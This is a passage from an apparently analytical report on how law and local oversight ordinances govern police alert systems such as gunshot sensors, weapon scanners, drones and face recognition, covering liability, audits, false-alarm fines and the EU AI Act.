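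These limits apply only if the secretary of homeland security determines that the attack was an act of terrorism. The act defines terrorism broadly and doesn't require a political motive, so a school massacre might qualify, but the handcuffing of a boy over a bag of chips would not. The law could therefore reduce what a vendor owes for missing a gun without changing its liability for a false alert. That would correct some of the imbalance, though Congress plainly didn't have alert thresholds in mind, but it would also reduce what people who had been shot could recover.

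The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can act without an injured plaintiff. In November 2024, it accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The agency cited a school where a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, half of its alarms were false. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims about its accuracy and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

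The school's experience shows the tradeoff that advertising had hidden. Depending on its setting, the same machine could miss more knives or stop more students with laptops. The FTC could punish Evolv for suggesting that schools didn't have to choose, but it had no power to say which setting a school should use. A company that published honest error rates for every setting would face little risk of FTC action.

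### When the threshold is bad and everyone follows the rule

Suppose a vendor sets its threshold low to meet a contract like New York's. The police chief orders a response to every alert, and dispatchers obey. Officers reach a street where someone has set off a firecracker. If they look around and leave, they have seized nobody, so no resident has a constitutional claim, even if this happens every week. If they stop a lone man who walks away quickly, a court following *Nimmer* or *Foster* may well find the stop lawful. Flaum quotes an earlier Supreme Court opinion that accepts the risk that officers "may stop innocent people." Without a constitutional violation, the man can't sue the city under *Monell* either.

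He has a better case if the officers had only the alert. Even then, their order was to go to the street, not to stop anyone there. He would need to show that the city knew officers were making such stops and failed to train them. Chicago's inspector general had published evidence of that kind, which may be one reason the city chose to pay.

| Legal route | Whom it reaches | Does it reach a badly set threshold? |
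|---|---|---|
| Suppressing evidence | Prosecutors, who lose the evidence | Only if the stop was unlawful and police found something |
| Section 1983 suit against an officer | The officer | No |
| Section 1983 suit under *Monell* | The city | Only if its policy led to unlawful stops |
| Illinois Civil Rights Act | The city | Possibly, if the harm falls unequally by race |
| Product liability or negligence | The vendor | Possibly, if someone can prove an injury and a safer setting |
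| FTC action | The vendor | Only if the vendor misdescribed its errors |

A 911 caller who waits while officers answer an alert probably can't hold anyone liable for the delay. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally doesn't require the government to protect people from private violence. Most negligence claims would also fail because the delay is too short and its cause too hard to trace.

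Many states also protect governments from negligence suits over policy decisions, on the theory that judges and juries shouldn't second-guess how officials balance competing public needs. Choosing an alert threshold requires that kind of balancing. A city whose council weighed false alerts against missed shootings and voted on the threshold would have a much stronger claim to immunity than one that never considered the number, which might have trouble showing that it had made a policy decision. Residents who disagreed with the council's choice would have to ask the council to change it.

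## Local oversight laws and their record

In most American cities, the council has never voted on an alert threshold. Police can often pay for a detection system from a grant or an existing budget and write its rules themselves. An oversight ordinance is a local law that requires police to get public approval first, or at least to publish a policy and regular reports on their surveillance technology.

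### How an oversight ordinance works

Oakland, California, adopted a fairly strict ordinance in 2018 and revised it in 2021. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires police who want a new tool to write an impact report and a use policy. The report explains how the tool works, what it costs, whom it might harm, what the alternatives are and how it has performed elsewhere, including known failures. The policy states what police may do with the tool and is legally enforceable.

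The city's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews both documents in public and advises the council. If the commission takes more than 90 days, police can go to the council without its advice. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective.

Police must then report every year on how they used the tool, what it cost, what complaints they received and whether it worked. They must also give the race of each person subjected to it, unless the commission decides that collecting this information would be too burdensome or intrusive. After reading the report, the council reconsiders its original judgment. If it reverses that judgment, police must stop using the tool.

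Anyone can ask a court to enforce the ordinance. If police use a tool on someone in violation of the ordinance or a use policy, that person can also claim at least $1,000, and the city pays their legal fees if they win. A lawyer might therefore be willing to take a case over a ten-minute stop. But a false alert from a properly approved system doesn't violate the ordinance, so a man stopped after a firecracker set off an alert would have a claim only if police had broken the use policy.

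### What six laws cover

The ordinances in San Diego and Berkeley work much like Oakland's, although Berkeley City Council's *Surveillance Technology Use and Community Safety Ordinance* (2018) does not provide for damages. San Francisco's was similar until voters loosened it for the police in 2024. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires police to publish policies but gives the council no vote on them.

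AB 481, a California state law, requires a city's governing body to approve an impact statement and a use policy before police acquire "military equipment," which includes drones, according to NACDL's *DDIC*, a guide to state drone laws. The law also covers ground robots but not gunshot-detection microphones or license plate readers.

| Law | Approval before purchase | Thresholds and errors | Automatic launch | New uses | Private lawsuits |
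|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | City council | Impact report covers algorithms and scores | Covered if the use policy says how drones launch | Council approval | Court orders; damages of at least $1,000 |
| San Diego (2024 text) | City council | Annual list of changes to a tool's capabilities | Covered if the use policy says how drones launch | Council approval | Damages of at least $1,000, unless the city fixes the violation within 30 days |
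| Berkeley | City council | General information on effectiveness | Covered if the use policy says how drones launch | Council approval | Court orders, after 90 days' notice |
| San Francisco, for police | Not needed at first; the board can disapprove after a year | No specific rule | Drones exempt | Same one-year rule | Court orders |
| POST Act, New York | None; police post a policy 90 days before use | No specific rule | Probably a capability the policy must describe | Police publish an addendum | None created |
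| AB 481, California | Governing body, for drones and robots | No specific rule | Covered if the use policy says how drones launch | Governing body's approval | None created |

None of the six laws requires police to publish a false-alert rate or get approval for a trigger threshold. San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) comes closest, requiring an annual list of software updates and configuration changes that expanded or reduced a tool's capabilities, with reasons. Lowering a threshold arguably expands what a sensor can detect, so it should be on that list. However, residents would learn of the change only afterward, and the city may leave out details it considers sensitive.

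This gap probably exists because the laws focus mainly on what data a tool collects about people, how long police keep it and who else can see it. That focus suits a plate reader that logs every passing car, but it is less useful for gunshot sensors, whose alerts can bring armed officers to a street without identifying anyone.

The ordinances also treat dispatch as routine office work. Oakland exempts computer-aided dispatch systems because, it says, they "do not pose significant civil liberty risks." That was reasonable when such systems mostly recorded calls and tracked patrol cars, but a dispatch system can now send a drone in response to an alert. Oakland's exemption ends if someone modifies the system to include surveillance technology. San Diego's exemption has no such condition and also covers 911 systems and software that police use to analyze data from approved technology. San Diego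 police could therefore argue that adding gun-detection software to approved cameras doesn't need a council vote.

A careful use policy could close much of the gap. Oakland police need a new council vote before they use a tool, or the information it provides, in a way the council hasn't approved. If the policy for gunshot sensors says that a dispatcher decides whether to send officers, the police chief can't switch to mandatory dispatch or automatic drone launches without going back to the council. If it says only that police will "respond to alerts," the chief probably can. The council could also write a threshold into the policy, perhaps a limit on unfounded alerts.

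New York's rule on new uses is weaker. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025) requires police to publish an addendum when they enhance a tool or use it in a new way, but not for routine updates that don't materially alter its functions. Police could easily describe lowering a detection threshold as a routine update. The public has 45 days to comment on a proposed policy, and the police commissioner must consider the comments but can reject all of them.

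### Proposition E and the cost of waiting

Police complain that approval rules delay useful tools while committees discuss paperwork. In Berkeley, for example, a drone needs a surveillance use policy, a military equipment use policy, an acquisition report and an impact statement, because the city's ordinance and AB 481 both apply. A council member's proposal from March 2026 would have accepted the two policies and sent the report and impact statement back to staff (City of Berkeley, 2026). In May, the council referred two other police tools, community video streams and investigative software, to a committee with a deadline of October 22, according to an agenda from the City of Berkeley (2026).

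Older tools are a larger problem, because a city has to review everything its police already own. San Diego first gave itself one year for this review, then extended the period to four years, until September 9, 2026. After that, staff must submit at least one older tool a month. At that minimum pace, submitting 60 tools would take five years. San Francisco also had to amend its rules for existing technology that was still awaiting approval five years after the city passed its ordinance (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2024).

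San Francisco voters responded to such complaints with Proposition E. The original ordinance, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), called for enforceable safeguards before the city deployed any surveillance technology. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, police can start using a tool immediately and have a year to submit a policy. They may then keep using it unless the Board of Supervisors passes an ordinance disapproving the policy. City and County of San Francisco's *Proposition E* (2024) describes this as letting police use a tool for at least one year before the board may disapprove. If the city bought a gunshot detection system that sent police out as often as Chicago's, they would respond to about 25,000 alerts in that year.

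Police drones are exempt from the surveillance ordinance, and security cameras can be too. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*, the surveillance ordinance doesn't apply to a camera that the police chief approves after a community meeting.

San Francisco's use of GPS trackers that officers fire at fleeing cars is a good test of both sides' arguments. Police started a trial on October 22, 2024, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* (2026). The supervisors approved the policy 9–1 more than 17 months later, on April 7, 2026. Under the old rule, police would have had to wait for that vote before using a device that might prevent dangerous car chases.

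The city's technology committee held its hearing and recommended the policy in September 2024, a month before the trial began. The supervisors might have voted that autumn if police had been waiting for permission, but officers had the trackers without it, so nobody had much reason to hurry.

The effect of delaying a surveillance tool depends on whether it works. If the University of Chicago Crime Lab was right that gunshot sensors saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago, about 42 more people would have died during a six-month review. If the sensors saved nobody, the review would have spared the city six months of fees and false alerts. San Francisco police credit their expanded surveillance for a 30% fall in crime in 2025, according to Xpress Magazine's *Surveillance City*, but crime was also falling nationwide.

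A trial with a fixed end date would address part of the police complaint without giving up control. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026) suggests this as a fallback for Berkeley. The council would set the measures of success by ordinance before a 12-month drone trial, and the program would end automatically unless the council renewed it. San Francisco also gives police a year to use a new tool, but it requires no measure of success, and police keep the tool if the supervisors do nothing.

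### What audits have found

New York City has the best public evidence on whether police follow such a law, because its Department of Investigation must audit them. In December 2024, the department's inspector general for the police examined the NYPD's published drone policy. The department's *Report Assessing NYPD's Compliance with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act* (2024) was the inspector general's third report on the POST Act.

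The NYPD's drone policy left out several of the drones' capabilities and misstated who supervised their deployment and how police kept flight logs, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Findings from DOI's 2024 report on NYPD's drone program* (2025). The separate policy on thermal cameras met the law's requirements. amNewYork reported that police had expanded their drone flights without following their own chain of command. Whether officers were breaking the rules or the published rules were wrong, a resident who read the policy would have been misinformed about who was responsible for a flight.

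An earlier audit by the same office, OIG-NYPD, found that police should have written a separate policy for a robot dog instead of covering it under an existing one. The office agreed that five other additions to existing policies were enhancements or new uses. Police accepted five of the audit's seven recommendations and rejected two. Across all subjects, they had rejected 47 of the inspector general's recommendations by 2026, about 17% of the total, according to the New York City Department of Investigation (2026).

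The city council responded in April 2025 by tightening the law. Police must now name the manufacturer and product covered by each policy, with some safety exceptions, and explain why a product that appears in several policies doesn't need its own policy. The package requires them to track the data they share, according to New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025). It also requires them to tell investigators twice a year which tools they have acquired or dropped, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Legislation on NYPD surveillance technology oversight* (2025). These changes fix much of what the auditors complained about, but still don't let anyone outside the police department block a tool.

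Another law in the package, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 55* (2025), requires a face recognition policy and regular audits. That same month, police arrested Trevis Williams after using face recognition to investigate a case of public lewdness. Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, said the man they wanted was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). A better written policy may not help much if officers overlook such differences.

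Audits also require someone to conduct them. *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* (Sussman, 2026) reported that New York's post of police inspector general was vacant in May 2026, and that the Department of Investigation said it had been waiting for its own new commissioner to fill it. That November, *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, 2026) reported that the city had paid for and adopted its police surveillance systems without the public oversight cities usually require. This overstates how common such requirements are, since most American cities have no oversight ordinance.

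Oakland's annual reviews are more regular but can be brief. Minutes published by the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) describe its discussion of the police drone report for 2024. A lieutenant gave an overview, and commissioners asked what data police collect to track the drones' use. The chair said that the benefits outweighed the costs, which is the finding the ordinance calls for. The discussion may have been more thorough than the minutes show, but they give no benefit or cost that a resident could check.

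### When a city breaks its own rules

Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires the city to publish a report on a surveillance tool at least 14 days before the council holds a hearing on it. In October 2022, the council voted 5–4 for a $7 million expansion of ShotSpotter, a system of gunshot sensors. Residents sued, arguing that the city hadn't published the report in time, and Michigan's Court of Appeals agreed in 2024.

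The missing report could have changed the outcome, since one different vote would have defeated the expansion. But the microphones kept operating during the case. A court that finds such a violation two years later has an awkward choice between shutting off a system the city now relies on and ordering officials to publish a report on a decision they have already made.

In 2020, San Francisco activists sued because police had watched protests through a business district's network of private cameras without approval from the city's Board of Supervisors. The trial judge ruled for the city. Police had used the same network for one day during the 2019 Pride celebrations, before the deadline for older technology, so the judge reasoned that it was an existing tool and did not need prior approval.

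New Orleans police got around the city's limit on face recognition without buying a system of their own. A 2022 ordinance let police use the technology to look for suspects in violent crimes, but not as a general surveillance tool. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, had been running live face recognition on more than 200 cameras for about two years. When a camera matched someone on the group's watchlist, officers received an alert on their phones. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts that April, after the newspaper began asking about them.

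The ordinance also required police to report their face recognition searches to the council, but the reports left out arrests that came from these alerts. Council members who relied on the reports would have believed the limit was working.

Other cities' laws would have covered this arrangement better. San Francisco's ordinance applies to oral agreements under which an outside group regularly gives the city surveillance data. Berkeley Municipal Code's *City Council Approval Requirement* forbids city staff to request or use face recognition results, whoever produced them. Oakland has a similar ban, but it also lets anyone give police evidence from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation. A private group with gunshot microphones could therefore probably send alerts to officers there as long as nobody signed an agreement.

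### Drone votes in 2026

Several councils considered police drones in 2026 and responded in different ways. The New Orleans council voted unanimously in August to require quarterly public reports on police drone operations as the department prepared to expand them, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Most oversight ordinances require only yearly reports. But the city had already relied on police reports to enforce its limit on face recognition, and those reports were incomplete. An outside auditor who could compare the drone reports with the flight data would make similar gaps less likely.

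A proposed drone trial in Minneapolis failed in July because the council split evenly, according to *Minneapolis Police Drone Expansion Fails in Deadlocked Council Vote* (2026). Supporters had argued that the drones could improve police responses. The result depended on the rule as much as on the members' views. Under San Francisco's one-year rule for other surveillance tools, police would have kept the tool after a tie, because the board could not have passed an ordinance disapproving it.

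St. Paul's leaders withdrew a planned vote on expanding police drones in September, saying that questions about surveillance, privacy and public trust had to come first (*St. Paul Leaders Halt Expansion of Police Drone Program* (2026)). The delay kept the program from growing while officials looked for answers, though postponing a vote can also be a way to avoid taking a position. EFF wants AB 481 to have a similar effect, saying that residents should be able to object before a city signs a contract.

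Berkeley's review was the most detailed. Maftah, of the University of California's Criminal Law & Justice Center, studied the city's drone proposal for its police oversight board and advised the council to reject it. The draft policy was strict in some ways, listing 11 emergency uses and requiring the watch commander, the police chief and the city manager to approve each one. These approvals would rule out automatic launch but would probably also remove most of the speed that makes drones attractive. The policy set no measures of success and didn't say what data the vendor could see.

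Some of Maftah's evidence against drones is weak. She compared San Francisco's success in solving crimes before and after police began using drones. For the three crimes with the most drone flights, the yearly improvement slowed by an average of 86 percentage points. That slowdown came from assault, which had improved by an improbable 264% the year before. The other two crimes show an average gain of 4 points. Maftah notes that the comparison can't establish cause, but it still features prominently in the review as a reason to reject the program. Council members need someone to check critics' numbers as well as the vendor's.

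### Charging for false alarms

Cities have regulated burglar alarms, one kind of automated alert, for decades. False alarms are so common that many cities require owners to register their systems and fine those who have more than a few false alarms a year. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a police guide published by the US Justice Department, puts the share of alarms that are false at 94% to 98%. Fines give owners a reason to repair faulty sensors or teach their cleaners the code.

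Some cities go further and don't send police until someone has checked the alarm. Since December 2000, Salt Lake City has required a private guard or another witness to confirm a burglary before officers respond, although they still go straight to panic and robbery alarms. Police responses to burglar alarms fell by about 90% in the first nine months, according to Sampson. The drop shows how much police time a city can free by declining unverified alerts. But the rule was bound to reduce responses, and the figure doesn't show how many burglars got away because police came later or not at all.

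Alarm ordinances often count an alarm as false if officers find no evidence of a crime. By that definition, 87% of New York's gunshot alerts in June 2023 would have been false alarms. The comparison is slightly unfair because a burglar usually leaves evidence, such as a broken lock or an open window, and a gunman may not. Even so, the city pays its gunshot vendor for alerts that police can't confirm, although homeowners are the ones who pay when police can't confirm a home alarm.

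New York's figures also give a rough estimate of the effect of a verification rule under which police respond only to gunshot alerts with a matching 911 call. If the 89 confirmed shootings with a matching call were the only such alerts, officers would have skipped 851 of the 940 alerts, or about 91%, close to the drop in Salt Lake City. They would also have skipped 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Responding to every alert therefore meant about 26 extra dispatches for each additional confirmed shooting.

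Losing a quarter of the real cases might be acceptable for burglaries, where victims mostly lose property, but it is much harder to accept for shootings, where someone may be bleeding. Sending a private guard toward gunfire would also be a bad idea. Sending a drone first would be safer, though it might miss a shell casing or someone shot indoors.

Fines would be easier to copy than verification. A contract that penalizes the vendor for alerts traced to harmless sources would work much like a fine. But a city shouldn't charge for every unconfirmed alert, because the vendor's easiest way to avoid paying would be to raise the detection threshold and miss real shootings.

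### Two people for a face match

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority to separately verify a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. Remote biometric identification means recognizing people from a distance by comparing them with a database. The rule applies to matches from live video and recordings, but not to one-to-one checks such as unlocking a phone with a face.

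How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independently the two decide. If each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, both will accept only 4% when they decide independently, but 20% when the second always follows the first. Seeing the same confidence score could also push both toward the same mistake. Requiring both to accept a match also increases wrongful rejections. If each independently rejects 10% of correct matches, together they will reject 19%.

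The exception is very broad. A country can drop the two-person rule for police, border control, migration and asylum if its law classes the rule as disproportionate. Police are the most likely to stop someone over a match, so the exception may weaken the protection where people most need it.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate part of the act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping an imminent attack. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. The act doesn't cover London because Britain left the EU.

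The two-person rule doesn't apply to gunshot alerts because they don't identify anyone. But the act also classes systems that dispatch police or prioritize emergency responses as high-risk, and software that turns a gunshot alert into a dispatch could well be one of them. Its maker would then have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. A police force would learn the error rate before relying on the alerts, which none of the six American laws ensures, but the public might still not see that rate.

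### Limits on armed drones and robots

Laws can also limit the damage a wrong alert can do by banning weapons on the machines that respond, which doesn't require knowing how often alerts are wrong. Illinois bars police from putting lethal or nonlethal weapons on drones (DroneDJ, *Illinois law OKs police drone crowd control, bans facial recognition*). The same 2023 law expands surveillance by letting police monitor parades and other large events from the air.

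North Dakota's 2015 law bans only lethal weapons on police drones. The bill originally banned all weapons, but legislators narrowed it after lobbying on behalf of police. Police there could legally fly a drone with pepper gel, like those at Deltona High School in Florida, while police in Illinois could not. A drone sent on a false alert in North Dakota could therefore injure someone before an officer arrived, though it probably would not kill them.

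In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors proposed letting police robots use lethal force in some circumstances, then banned it after a public outcry, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*. They took up the issue because AB 481 required a vote on the police department's military equipment policy. Without that law, residents might never have known that police wanted the option.

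The case for letting police use robots for lethal force rests largely on Dallas, where police killed an active shooter in 2016 with a robot carrying an explosive. A grand jury found the killing justified. But the officers knew whom they were facing and decided to use the robot themselves, so the incident provides little support for arming a machine that responds to a sensor. Using robots for nonlethal force has more defenders. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a ban on weaponized robots because he thought police sometimes need remotely operated ones that can use less-lethal force. A similar bill failed in Massachusetts, even though Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs for police, supported it.

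The Policing Project at New York University recommends a moratorium on the use of force by police robots until there is better evidence. It also says that a person must oversee a robot's interactions with the public and be accountable for them, even if the robot moves by itself.

None of these laws would have changed what happened to Taki Allen at Kenwood High School, because officers were holding the guns there. A police department could write a similar limit for its officers. When an unconfirmed alert comes only from a camera, they could approach from behind cover and keep their guns pointed away from people until one of them sees a weapon. Officers would object that the delay could get them killed if the alert was right, and that risk is real. But fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools required a call to police, so responding to every alert as if it were right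 puts many more students than officers at risk.
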